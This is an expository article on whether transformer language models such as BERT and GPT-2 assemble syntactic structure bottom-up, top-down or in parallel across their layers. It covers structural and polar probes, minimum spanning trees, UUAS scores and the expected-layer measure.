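# Bottom-up, top-down or parallel: how language models assemble syntactic structure across their layers

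## Three possible orders of assembly

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It updates these vectors in a fixed series of steps, called layers, and uses the final vectors to predict words. Nobody gives the network a grammar, but researchers can recover much of a sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of which words depend on which, from the vectors in the middle layers. Each vector starts out encoding only a word and its position. The tree becomes readable over the following layers, and some parts may become readable before others. Small phrases might come first, the frame of the clause that holds them together might come first, or both might emerge at the same time.

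In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) called these possibilities bottom-up, top-down and parallel derivation. In their tests of two model families, BERT built syntactic structure bottom-up, while GPT-2's derivation was close to parallel.

### What a layer does to a word

*Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), describes a word's path through the network as a stream. The stream starts with the input embedding (layer 0), which combines a stored vector for the word with information about its position. Each layer then adds two things to the stream.

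The first addition comes from attention, which mixes in material from other words. In simplified form the attention output for word *i* is a weighted sum,

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the incoming vector of word *j* and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. A weight is large when the vectors of the two words match well, and training determines what counts as a match. After attention, a small feedforward network transforms each word's vector separately and adds its result to the stream. Models stack anywhere from 12 to 96 or more such layers.

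Only attention moves information between words. In each layer, it uses the vectors from the previous layer, so a computation that needs the result of an earlier exchange between words has to wait for the next layer. This constraint is the mechanical reason to expect models to assemble syntactic structure in some order.

Models differ in which words the sum covers. In an autoregressive model such as GPT-2 or Llama, it covers word *i* and the words before it, because the model learns by predicting the next word. In a masked model such as BERT, it covers the whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that this would make next-word prediction pointless, since the answer is already in the input. BERT therefore trains on a fill-in-the-blank task, in which it has to restore the originals of a randomly chosen 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words).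 The training procedure replaces 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the sentence "The concert caused a major stir", an example from Someya and colleagues, BERT's vector for *The* can absorb information about *caused* from layer 1 onward. In GPT-2, later words don't affect the vector of *The* at any layer, and the vector of *concert* never receives information from *caused*. If a link between *concert* and *caused* can be read from GPT-2, it is because the vector of *caused* has picked up information about *concert*.

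### The tree of the example sentence

A dependency tree links words directly to words. Each link, or edge, runs from a head to a dependent that modifies or completes it. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives three conditions for a tree: one word, the root, has no head; every other word has exactly one head; and a unique path leads from the root to each word. In the example, the root is the verb *caused*. Its dependents are *concert*, the head noun of the subject, and *stir*, the head noun of the object. *The* depends on *concert*, and *a* and *major* depend on *stir*.

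```
caused
├── concert
│   └── The
└── stir
    ├── a
    └── major
```

The six words (leaving out the full stop) are joined by five edges, which Someya and colleagues sort into two classes. Macro edges join the root verb to its direct dependents (here caused–concert and caused–stir) and together form the frame of the clause. Micro edges lie inside a single phrase (The–concert in the subject, a–stir and major–stir in the object).

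Linguists also describe sentences by their constituents, groups of words that behave as units. The lecture slides *Syntax* (Shi, 2026) mark constituents with brackets, which would make the example ((The concert) (caused (a major stir))). This bracketing includes a unit that the dependency tree lacks, the verb phrase *caused a major stir*. In the constituent tree, the verb joins its object before the resulting phrase joins the subject, whereas in the dependency tree the subject and object both attach directly to the verb at the same level. A strict bottom-up builder of constituents would therefore assemble the clause frame in two steps, which the macro class groups together.

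The division into macro and micro also depends on annotation conventions. In "The match ended in a goalless draw", another sentence from the same article, the annotation makes *in* a dependent of *ended* and *draw* a dependent of *in*. The Universal Dependencies scheme, which Jurafsky and Martin follow, instead attaches *draw* to *ended* and *in* to *draw*. So the macro edge is ended–in under the first scheme and ended–draw under the second. Micro edges can also differ in depth. Under the first scheme, in–draw is one level above a–draw, but both count as micro. "The concert caused a major stir" is shallow enough to avoid these complications.

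### How a probe reads the vectors

To find out what a layer contains, researchers train a probe. They run annotated sentences through the language model, collect the vectors from one layer, and fit a small separate model to predict the annotations from them. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs in new sentences, the layer carries that information in a form a small model can extract. For trees, researchers usually use the structural probe, which tests for distances between word vectors that match distances in the tree.

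Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they coded, 85 percent recovered syntactic information. Among 56 studies that reported where probes did best, the middle layers were the most common answer. The reviewers add that these studies usually describe the middle layers as stronger in syntax than the others, without claiming that the others lack it. They also note that "middle" and "upper" do not mean the same thing in every article. They think the literature favours gradual, overlapping change over a strict pipeline with one job per layer.

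BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results in the review, and only 13 percent of the studies compare masked with autoregressive models, so general claims about language models may apply only to BERT.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that information when predicting words. So when a study reports that an edge "emerges" at layer 4, we can safely conclude only that a probe can recover the edge from about layer 4 on.

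### Bottom-up, top-down, parallel

Under the bottom-up hypothesis, the micro edges become readable in lower layers, and higher layers then combine the finished phrases into the macro structure. Someya and colleagues named it after the similar order used by the arc-standard parser, a classic program for building dependency trees. *Incrementality in Deterministic Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, 2004) describes this parser, which moves words one by one from the input onto a stack. It can link the top two words on the stack and remove the dependent. Because a removed word can receive no dependents, the parser must attach all of a word's dependents before linking that word to its head.

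On the example the parser can proceed as follows:

1. It stacks *The* and *concert*, links The–concert and removes *The*.
2. It stacks *caused*, links caused–concert and removes *concert*.
3. It stacks *a*, *major* and *stir*, then links major–stir and a–stir.
4. It links caused–stir, which leaves only the root.

The parser builds the macro edge caused–concert second here, before it has reached the object. The rules would also let it postpone that edge to the end, so that all three micro edges came before both macro edges. Arc-standard guarantees an order only within each branch of the tree, so The–concert precedes caused–concert, and the two edges inside the object precede caused–stir. The hypothesis about layers is stronger, since it places micro edges as a class below macro edges.

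Top-down derivation reverses the sequence, so lower layers build the clause frame and higher layers build the insides of phrases. The model for this order is a parser by Hayashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2012), in *Head-driven Transition-based Parsing with Top-down Prediction*. It starts from an artificial root symbol and predicts the main verb, then a dependent of the verb, then a dependent of that dependent, and so on. In the example, it would predict *caused*, then *concert*, then *The*, and only then start confirming words from the left edge of the sentence. After dealing with the subject and the verb, it would predict *stir*, and then *a* and *major*.

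The analogy is loose, because Hayashi and colleagues' parser predicts from head to dependent but records an edge only when everything below that edge is complete. In their worked example, "I saw a girl", the parser records the edge between *girl* and *a* before the edge between *saw* and *girl*. For "The concert caused a major stir", it would record The–concert before caused–concert and both inner edges of the object before caused–stir, just as arc-standard does. If a network worked like this parser, the result would depend on whether a probe detected the early predictions or only the recorded edges. Nivre uses "top-down" only for the order of attachment, in which a word gets its head before it gets its own dependents, with no prediction involved. The layer hypothesis is closer to Nivre's usage, because it concerns which edges become readable first.

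In a parallel derivation, micro and macro edges develop at about the same rate. Someya and colleagues find no clear counterpart among classical parsers, most of which work mainly bottom-up or mainly top-down. Nivre's arc-eager parser combines the two, attaching dependents to the left of their head bottom-up and those to the right top-down, but it adds only one edge at a time. A transformer layer updates every word at once, so several edges can develop together.

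For the example sentence, the idealised predictions are these.

| Hypothesis | Low layer | Middle layer | High layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | The–concert, a–stir and major–stir readable; neither noun tied to the verb | caused–concert and caused–stir emerging | all five edges |
| Top-down | caused–concert and caused–stir readable; *The*, *a* and *major* not yet placed | The–concert, a–stir and major–stir emerging | all five edges |
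| Parallel | faint traces of all five edges | all five stronger, to a similar degree | all five edges |

The last column is the same for all three, so a good tree in the upper layers is no evidence for any of them. They can be told apart only in the layers where scores are still rising. The parallel hypothesis is hard to establish because real scores rise gradually and are averaged over thousands of sentences. It predicts no difference between the two classes of edge, but a measurement too coarse to detect a difference would produce the same result, as would a model that assembled half its sentences bottom-up and half top-down.

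One reason to expect bottom-up assembly is that patterns between neighbouring words are easy to learn, such as the article followed by a noun in *The concert*. The case for top-down assembly is that local decisions go wrong without a view of the whole sentence. Hayashi and colleagues built a top-down parser because they thought bottom-up parsers handled only local information and did worse on clauses and coordination. The improvement was small. On English newspaper text, with the widest search they tried, their parser assigned the right head to 92.6 percent of words, against about 92.3 percent for a bottom-up (arc-standard) parser they ran for comparison, and it found the root in 96.6 percent of sentences, against 96.1 percent. Both orders produce good parsers, so accuracy alone gives little reason to expect a trained network to use one rather than the other.

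### Order across layers, words and training

"Order" can refer to three different sequences here, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

The three hypotheses describe the order in which a trained model assembles the syntactic structure of a fixed sentence, from the model's first layer to its last.

Order across words is the order in which structure can grow as a reader or a program takes in a sentence from left to right. After two words of the example, only The–concert can exist. The third word makes caused–concert possible, and the other three edges have to wait for *stir*, the last word. The macro edge caused–concert therefore always precedes the micro edges a–stir and major–stir, for reasons unrelated to layers. Nivre studied this kind of order as incrementality, which in its strict form requires the input so far to form a single connected structure at every moment. He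 proved that dependency parsers of the type he studied cannot always meet this requirement. For example, *a* and *major* have no link to each other and must wait for their noun. On a sample of Swedish text, his arc-eager parser met the requirement in 68.9 percent of its intermediate states.

Order across training is the order in which a network learns different structures. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial grammars and found that they first learned statistics of two or three neighbouring symbols and picked up deeper structure later. Learning in this order does not imply bottom-up assembly across layers, because a network could learn noun phrases in its first weeks of training and clause frames months later, yet have both readable at the same layer once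 trained.

Because of these distinctions, Someya and colleagues write "derivation" rather than "parsing strategy", which usually means a way of building a tree step by step while reading. They trace a process they call atemporal, in which the whole sentence is present from the beginning and structure develops across the layers. They centred the study on BERT because it fits that description. In GPT-2, the order of the words also matters, because each word has its own column of layers and each column has access only to columns on its left. Their method still yields a score for every layer of GPT-2, but it cannot trace how the tree grows from one word to the next.

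Parser vocabulary can also mislead because a deterministic parser never takes back a link, whereas a transformer can revise. A model could therefore build upward first and then correct downward, which none of the three hypotheses covers. In the example, *a major* can be a complete noun phrase (an army officer) and *stir* is often a verb, so low layers working from neighbouring words might link *a* to *major*. Once higher layers had represented the clause structure, in which *caused* needs an object, they could drop that link and attach both words to *stir*. Parley reports a broadly similar computation, an upward pass followed by a downward one, in the models trained on artificial grammars. If BERT or GPT-2 worked this way, a–stir could become readable after caused–stir even though assembly had started at the bottom, and a study that measured only which class of edge came first might well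 record the sentence as top-down.

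## Reading a syntax tree from one layer

Testing the three hypotheses requires a tree from every layer, even those where it is still poor. Most studies obtain the trees with the structural probe. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced this method and tested it on BERT and on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer.

The probe treats a tree as a table of distances. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so *The* and *stir* in "The concert caused a major stir" are three edges apart (The–concert–caused–stir). The full table for the sentence is:

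| | concert | caused | a | major | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| concert | | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| caused | | | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a | | | | 2 | 1 |
| major | | | | | 1 |

The five entries of 1 are the five edges, so anyone with the table can redraw the tree, except for the direction of its edges. If a layer's vectors yield a good approximation of the table, they also yield a good approximation of the tree.

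### From vectors to distances

A word's vector also carries its meaning, its position and much else, so the plain distance between two vectors need not reflect syntax. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that some part of the vector space does reflect it, and that a linear map can isolate that part. The map is a matrix $B$, which turns a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers into one of equal or smaller length by taking weighted sums of its entries. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length of the difference between their mapped vectors:

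$$\hat d_{ij} = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of word *i* at the chosen layer. (If the model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average their vectors.) Training adjusts $B$ until the predicted distances come close to the true distances $d_{ij}$ across thousands of annotated sentences. For a sentence of *n* words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\lvert d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}\rvert$$

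Dividing by $n^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the loss. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which explains the method step by step, omits the absolute-value bars from the formula. Minimizing the loss as printed there would make every distance as large as possible.

Each layer has its own $B$, which has to work for every sentence, including new ones. Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for BERT and ELMo but not for simple baselines such as ELMo's layer 0, whose vectors contain no information about the surrounding words.

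*Derivational Probing* gives the distance without the square, as $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert$. For a fixed $B$, the tree is the same either way, because squaring preserves the ranking of the distances. But training with the two versions produces different maps, and *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that the squared version works considerably better in practice.

Geometry suggests a reason. In the example, *stir* has three neighbours (*caused*, *a* and *major*), each at distance 1 from *stir* and 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, *stir* would have to lie halfway between *caused* and *a*, and also halfway between *caused* and *major*. That would put *a* and *major* in the same place, although they should be 2 apart. With squared distances, the table fits exactly if each edge has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between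 two words then equals the number of edges between them. Anyone comparing scores across studies should check whether the code uses ordinary or squared distances.

### From distances to a tree

Suppose that a probe on one of the lower layers gives these invented distances:

| | concert | caused | a | major | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| concert | | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
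| caused | | | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| a | | | | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| major | | | | | 0.8 |

The worst entry is caused–a, at 1.1 instead of 2. Since hardly any entry is exactly 1, the edges can't simply be read off. The next step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without loops at the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, use Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from the shortest upward and accepts each one unless its two words are already connected:

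1. It accepts major–stir (0.8).
2. It accepts The–concert (0.9).
3. It accepts a–stir (1.0).
4. It accepts caused–a (1.1), which is wrong.
5. It accepts concert–caused (1.2), which completes the tree.

The next pair is *caused* and *stir* (1.4), but they are already connected through *a*, so the tree has no edge between them. Someya and colleagues use Prim's algorithm instead, which finds the same tree as long as no two distances are equal.

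The usual score is the unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the share of true edges that the predicted tree contains. It ignores which word of an edge is the head and what grammatical relation holds between them. Here the score is 4/5, or 80 percent. A random tree over *n* words contains, on average, 2/*n* of the true edges. That is 33 percent for six words but 10 percent for twenty, so short sentences inflate a probe's score.

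Splitting the score by class gives a micro score of 3/3 and a macro score of 1/2. The annotation supplies the root for this split, so the probe doesn't have to find it. A layer with these scores appears to be partway through bottom-up assembly.

### One error, two scores

A tree over six words has five edges, so a predicted tree that misses a true edge must contain a wrong one. In the example, the wrong link caused–a forms a loop with two true edges, caused–stir and a–stir. A minimum spanning tree leaves out the longest link of any loop. The predicted tree therefore misses whichever true edge is longer, caused–stir or a–stir, and this determines whether the missing edge is a macro edge or a micro edge.

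If the micro distance a–stir worsens from 1.0 to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, the algorithm still accepts caused–a, but it then reaches caused–stir before a–stir and drops a–stir.

| Distance a–stir | Distance caused–stir | UUAS | Macro score | Micro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/3 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 4/5 | 2/2 | 2/3 |

The macro score has doubled although no macro distance has changed. Someya and colleagues take both scores from one full spanning tree, so their macro and micro curves depend on each other in the same way. This dependence can exaggerate a small difference between the classes. Even if macro distances lag only slightly behind micro distances, a wrong edge like caused–a will make the tree lose a whole correct macro edge while the micro score stays perfect. Such wrong edges are likely, because structural probes are biased towards linking nearby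 words, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found.

Some wrong links compete only with edges of one class, as a–major does with micro edges and concert–stir does with macro edges. A simple safeguard is to plot the average predicted distances of the true macro and micro edges separately, next to the UUAS curves. In the second scenario, that plot would show the micro distances getting worse and the macro distances staying the same.

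### One layer or a mix of layers

The most direct method is to train a probe on the vectors of a single layer and repeat this for every layer. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did so for 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. The curve can be irregular, as in the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, where most layers scored low but layer 13 exceeded 70 percent.

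Someya and colleagues used a scalar mix instead. For layer $\ell$ they gave the probe a weighted average of all the vectors a word has had so far, from layer 0 up to $\ell$:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} w_k h_i^k$$

The weights $w_k$ are positive, add up to one, and are learned together with the scaling factor $\gamma$ and the matrix $B$. A probe on the mix up to layer 8 can give layer 8 almost no weight and so score about as well as a probe on the mix up to layer 7. Adding a layer should therefore hardly lower the score. In BERT, the score levelled off around the middle layers, and Someya and colleagues attribute the lack of a later decline to the mix.

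A single-layer score measures how readable the tree is at that layer, while the mix measures how readable it has become by that layer. The mix therefore suits calculating the expected layer, which is the average layer at which a score improves. However, it cannot show whether later layers preserve an edge. If a model built an edge at layer 4 and overwrote it at layer 9, the edge would still count toward the mix's score at layer 12.

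The same weights also apply to every pair of words, and only five of the fifteen pairs in the example are edges. Training may give more weight to a layer because it helps with distant pairs such as The–major, even if another layer is better for the edges.

Agarwal and colleagues also subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at every later layer, to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. A scalar mix, by contrast, always includes layer 0, so low-layer scores from the two studies are hard to compare.

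### Treebank and probe

The annotation defines what counts as a correct tree. Hewitt and Manning used newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and converted its hand-made constituent trees to dependencies. Agarwal and colleagues used the same text, but with trees from an automatic parser. Someya and colleagues automatically parsed 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. If an automatic parser makes a systematic mistake, that mistake counts as correct and the probe learns to reproduce it.

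Including punctuation also matters. Earlier probing studies had usually left it out, but in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) kept it in training and evaluation because they were interested in the full parsing task. In the example, the full stop would normally attach to *caused*. That link is a third macro edge by the definition used here, although it has nothing to do with the clause frame.

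Choosing how powerful the probe should be is harder. A linear probe can stretch, rotate and discard directions but can do little other computation, so a good score is fairly strong evidence that the structure is already in the vectors. Researchers have also built nonlinear probes and probes that measure distance in hyperbolic space, where volume grows fast enough with radius to fit large trees. A nonlinear probe might detect an edge at an earlier layer than a linear probe does. If low layers encoded the clause frame nonlinearly and noun phrases linearly, a linear probe would detect the noun phrases first, which would look like bottom-up assembly, while a stronger probe would detect both at once. However, with the stronger probe it is less clear whether the network or the probe worked out the tree.

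As a baseline, Diego-Simón and colleagues ran the spanning-tree step on untransformed vectors, and the trained probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately. A network with random weights is another useful baseline. For a study of order, it makes sense to run these baselines separately for macro and micro edges, because word identity and position may help the probe more on one class than on the other.

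### Trees from attention scores

Attention weights are another source of syntax trees. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of words. *More Room for Language* (2024) uses a method that needs no training. For each head, the method multiplies the weight from word *i* to word *j* by the weight from *j* to *i*, finds the spanning tree with the largest total weight, and computes that tree's UUAS. The main result is the best head's score.

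BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the best head is chosen from 144, and the best head for noun phrases may not be the best for clause frames. The method also fails on autoregressive models without modification. In GPT-2, the attention weight from a word to any later word is zero, so the product of the weights in the two directions is always zero. Adding the two weights would avoid this.

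*An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracts trees with labelled edges from attention scores, also without training an additional network. According to its code repository, *IPBP* by ChristLBUPT, the method collects the attention scores, estimates their distribution for each type of dependency, and measures how much information each head carries about the type. It then uses these estimates to infer a tree for a new sentence. The method still needs annotated sentences because it estimates distributions for specific dependency types. The repository also includes an analysis that correlates the average height of a dependency type in the tree with the layers whose attention is most informative about it. This is close to the question of macro and micro order, but it concerns attention instead of vectors.

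An attention head can link words that are more than one edge apart in a syntax tree. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) examined whether heads in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large align with paths of two or three edges as well as single edges. In "The match ended in a goalless draw", a head that links *ended* to *in* follows a two-edge path in Universal Dependencies (ended–draw–in), with one macro edge and one micro edge.

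A layer's attention score reflects which words exchange information at that layer, whereas its vector score also reflects what earlier layers added. An edge could therefore show up in attention at layer 3, disappear from attention at layer 4 and remain readable from the vectors for many layers.

### The type and direction of an edge

The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because distances have no direction. Hewitt and Manning partly addressed this with a second linear map, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth in the tree. The deeper word in any edge is the dependent, but depth still doesn't show whether that dependent is a subject or an object.

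Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added an angle to the distance. Their polar probe represents an edge as the difference $s = h_i - h_j$ between its two word vectors. Training adds to the structural loss a second term, the average over pairs of edges of

$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - t\big)^2$$

where *t* is 1 if the two edges have the same grammatical type and 0 otherwise. The term pulls all subject edges into line with one another and pushes them to right angles with object edges. The average arrow for each type then serves as a reference. The probe assigns a new edge to the type whose reference arrow lies closest to the same line, and whether the edge points along the arrow or against it determines which word is the head.

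The polar probe did best at layer 16 in all three models analysed in detail. There it got the words, direction and type of an edge right in 70.2 percent of cases for BERT-large, 62.9 percent for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent for Mistral-7B. Layer 16 is two thirds of the way up BERT-large, which has 24 layers, but halfway up the other two, which have 32. The polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's, so adding information about types did not make the distances less accurate.

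Unlike UUAS, the polar probe can show whether a model links *concert* to *caused* at one layer and marks *concert* as the subject only at a later one. Its scores for edge type need careful interpretation, however. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe separated edge types with a score of 95 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent, but raw vectors without any probe already reached 80 percent. They think raw vectors score this high because words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, cluster together. The word classes in an article–noun edge like The–concert almost give away its type, but they do not help distinguish caused–concert from caused–stir, since both join a verb and a noun. Types may therefore become readable at earlier layers for micro edges than for macro edges simply because they are easier to guess.

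### Probing for constituents

Distances between words do not directly identify constituents such as the verb phrase *caused a major stir*. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) measured how many constituents dependency trees leave out. In the Penn Treebank, 97 percent of the word groups defined by dependency trees also occur in the constituent trees, but only 54 percent of the groups in the constituent trees occur in the dependency trees.

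They trained linear classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT, all of which can use context on both sides of a word. One task takes the vectors of two words and predicts the label of the smallest constituent that contains both. A second, called chunking, predicts whether a word begins, continues or ends its smallest phrase, or forms a phrase by itself. To rebuild a whole tree, they used the labels of neighbouring words together with the change in depth from one pair to the next. For the example sentence the targets would be:

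| Neighbouring words | Smallest shared constituent | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The, concert | noun phrase | one level below the sentence |
| concert, caused | sentence | top |
| caused, a | verb phrase | one level down |
| a, major | noun phrase | one more level down |
| major, stir | noun phrase | same level |

These rows are enough to reconstruct the bracketing. With RoBERTa, the rebuilt trees reached an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and spurious constituents) of 82.6, against 51.4 for a BERT network with random weights. The gap of about 31 points is the best measure of what the language model contributes, since the classifier achieved the rest with very little information from the network.

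Arps and colleagues also checked whether the probe relied on meaning. They replaced two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical surroundings, which turned "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V." into "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls". When they trained and tested the probe on such text, its F1 score fell to 72.8, still 28 points above the random network's score. Part of the drop may come from replacements that broke the grammar.

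The rebuilt trees don't show the order in which the model assembles structure, because the classifier saw vectors from several layers at once. The two simpler tasks were also run layer by layer. Accuracy at identifying the smallest constituent shared by two words was best at layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa and layers 6 to 8 of BERT. Comparing this task with chunking doesn't isolate the difference between macro and micro structure, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers. Words far apart usually share only the sentence itself, so distance alone is often enough to predict the answer. For such pairs, the classifiers relied partly on position information in layer 0, where the model has not yet processed any context.

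A constituency probe could still test whether the verb joins its object before its subject, which UUAS cannot measure. A fair test would compare the pair *caused, a* with the pair *concert, caused* at each layer, since the words in both pairs are adjacent.

### Distinctions outside the dependency tree

A probe trained on dependency distances can pick up structure that the dependency tree lacks. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, applied Hewitt and Manning's ready-made probe for layer 16 of BERT-large to sentences that have the same relevant dependency distances but different trees in Minimalism, a Chomskyan theory of grammar. The probe predicted different distances for these sentences.

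Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended the test to 13 autoregressive models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and to every layer. They built 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

- *What did she see him eat?* (bare)
- *What did she expect him to eat?* (infinitival)
- *What did she think he ate?* (finite)

In the dependency trees of all three versions, *what* is two edges from the pronoun (*him* or *he*), and the pronoun is one edge from the verb (*eat* or *ate*). In Minimalism, the versions differ in their number of phases, which are stretches of structure that the grammar completes and closes off as units. *What* crosses one phase boundary as it moves to the front of the question in the bare version, two in the infinitival and three in the finite.

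In all 13 models, the distance between *what* and the pronoun was larger in the finite questions than in the bare ones, and in the median model this held at 94 percent of layers. Compared with the bare questions, the distance between the pronoun and its verb was smaller when the clause was finite and larger when it was infinitival, and each of these two effects appeared at most layers in every model. The shifts were modest, about 5 to 20 percent of the baseline distance.

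Word distance can explain the larger infinitival value, because *to* stands between *him* and *eat*, but not the smaller finite value, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both *him eat* and *he ate*. Chen and Chin suggest, as one possible account, that two words' vectors are closer together when the words share a completed phase. This claim about vectors is not part of Minimalism.

Agreement is another possible explanation, because only the finite clause pairs a subject form like *he* with a tensed verb. A control with the main verb fixed as *expect* reproduced the difference between infinitival and finite clauses in all 13 models. But the finite value was no longer reliably below the bare baseline, and its median effect was slightly positive in four models. The control therefore supports the ranking of the two clause types more firmly than the reversal around the baseline, and a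 ranking without the reversal could come from the intervening *to*. Chen and Chin address these alternatives by intervening on the main verb's vector.

For the distance between *what* and the pronoun, Chen and Chin compared the layer where the finite effect was strongest with the layer where the infinitival effect was strongest. The two layers differed in all 13 models. A researcher who reports only the peak of each effect is therefore comparing different layers, each chosen because it gives the largest number. Chen and Chin instead report the share of layers at which an effect goes in the predicted direction and is significant after correction for the number of layers tested.

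That share guards against picking a favourable layer, but it doesn't show where the effect occurs. An effect that holds at 60 percent of layers could be mostly in the lower or upper part of the stack. Peaks at different layers don't establish the order in which structures are assembled either, because an effect can appear early and be strongest late. To study order, researchers need the curve of the effect across all layers for each structure. They can still use the share to check that the effect doesn't depend on one or two layers.

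## Turning layer scores into an order

Scoring every layer separately for micro and macro edges produces two curves. To decide which class comes first, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number, the expected layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) introduced this measure in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* to compare whole tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging and coreference. *Derivational Probing* applies it to the two classes of edge.

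### The expected layer

Let $S(\ell)$ be the score of a probe that has access to layers 0 to $\ell$, and let $L$ be the number of layers. The gain at layer $\ell$ is $S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)$. The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its gain:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{S(L)-S(0)}$$

The denominator is the total gain. Tenney and colleagues interpret the result as roughly the layer at which the probe gets an example right, given that it does so at some layer above 0.

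Take a four-layer model with invented micro scores of .50, .70, .80, .85 and .85 for layers 0 to 4. The gains are .20, .10, .05 and 0, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1(.20)+2(.10)+3(.05)+4(0)}{.35} = \frac{.55}{.35} \approx 1.6$$

Macro scores of .20, .30, .50, .75 and .80 have gains of .10, .20, .25 and .05, and their expected layer is 1.45/.60, or about 2.4. Macro edges improve later than micro edges, which is a bottom-up result. The other two orders could look like this:

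| Order | Edges | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | micro | .50 | .70 | .80 | .85 | .85 | 1.6 |
| | macro | .20 | .30 | .50 | .75 | .80 | 2.4 |
| Top-down | micro | .50 | .55 | .65 | .80 | .85 | 2.6 |
| | macro | .20 | .50 | .70 | .78 | .80 | 1.7 |
| Parallel | micro | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .85 | 2.3 |
| | macro | .20 | .37 | .54 | .71 | .80 | 2.3 |

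Each class's starting score is the same in all three cases, and so is its final score. Even in the top-down case, the micro score is higher than the macro score at layers 0 and 1. The expected layer therefore orders the classes by when their scores improve, which can differ from the order in which they reach a given accuracy.

Rearranging the formula makes its weaknesses easier to see:

$$E = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S(L)-S(\ell)}{S(L)-S(0)}$$

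Each term is the share of the total gain still missing at one layer. For the bottom-up micro edges, the shares are 100, 43, 14 and 0 percent, which add up to 1.57. On a plot, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level, divided by the total gain.

### What the number hides

Suppose a class of edges scores .75 at layers 0 to 3 and .80 at layer 4. Its expected layer is 4, the highest possible value in this model, although 15 of every 16 edges the probe ever recovers were readable before the model had processed any context. Tenney and colleagues deliberately left out whatever the probe could solve at layer 0, because they wanted to study what the later layers do with context. This can exclude most of the data. In their main test set, 89 percent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

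A small total gain also makes the expected layer unstable. If the scores at layers 1 to 3 were .77 instead of .75, the expected layer would fall from 4 to 2.8. The same two-point increase in the bottom-up macro curve would lower its expected layer by only 0.1, because the total gain there is twelve times as large. Micro edges often start from a higher score and so have less to gain, which usually makes their expected layer less certain than that of macro edges.

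The expected layer also doesn't depend on the final score. A macro curve that levels off at .40 can have the same expected layer as one that reaches .95, even though most of the clause frame never becomes readable in the first case.

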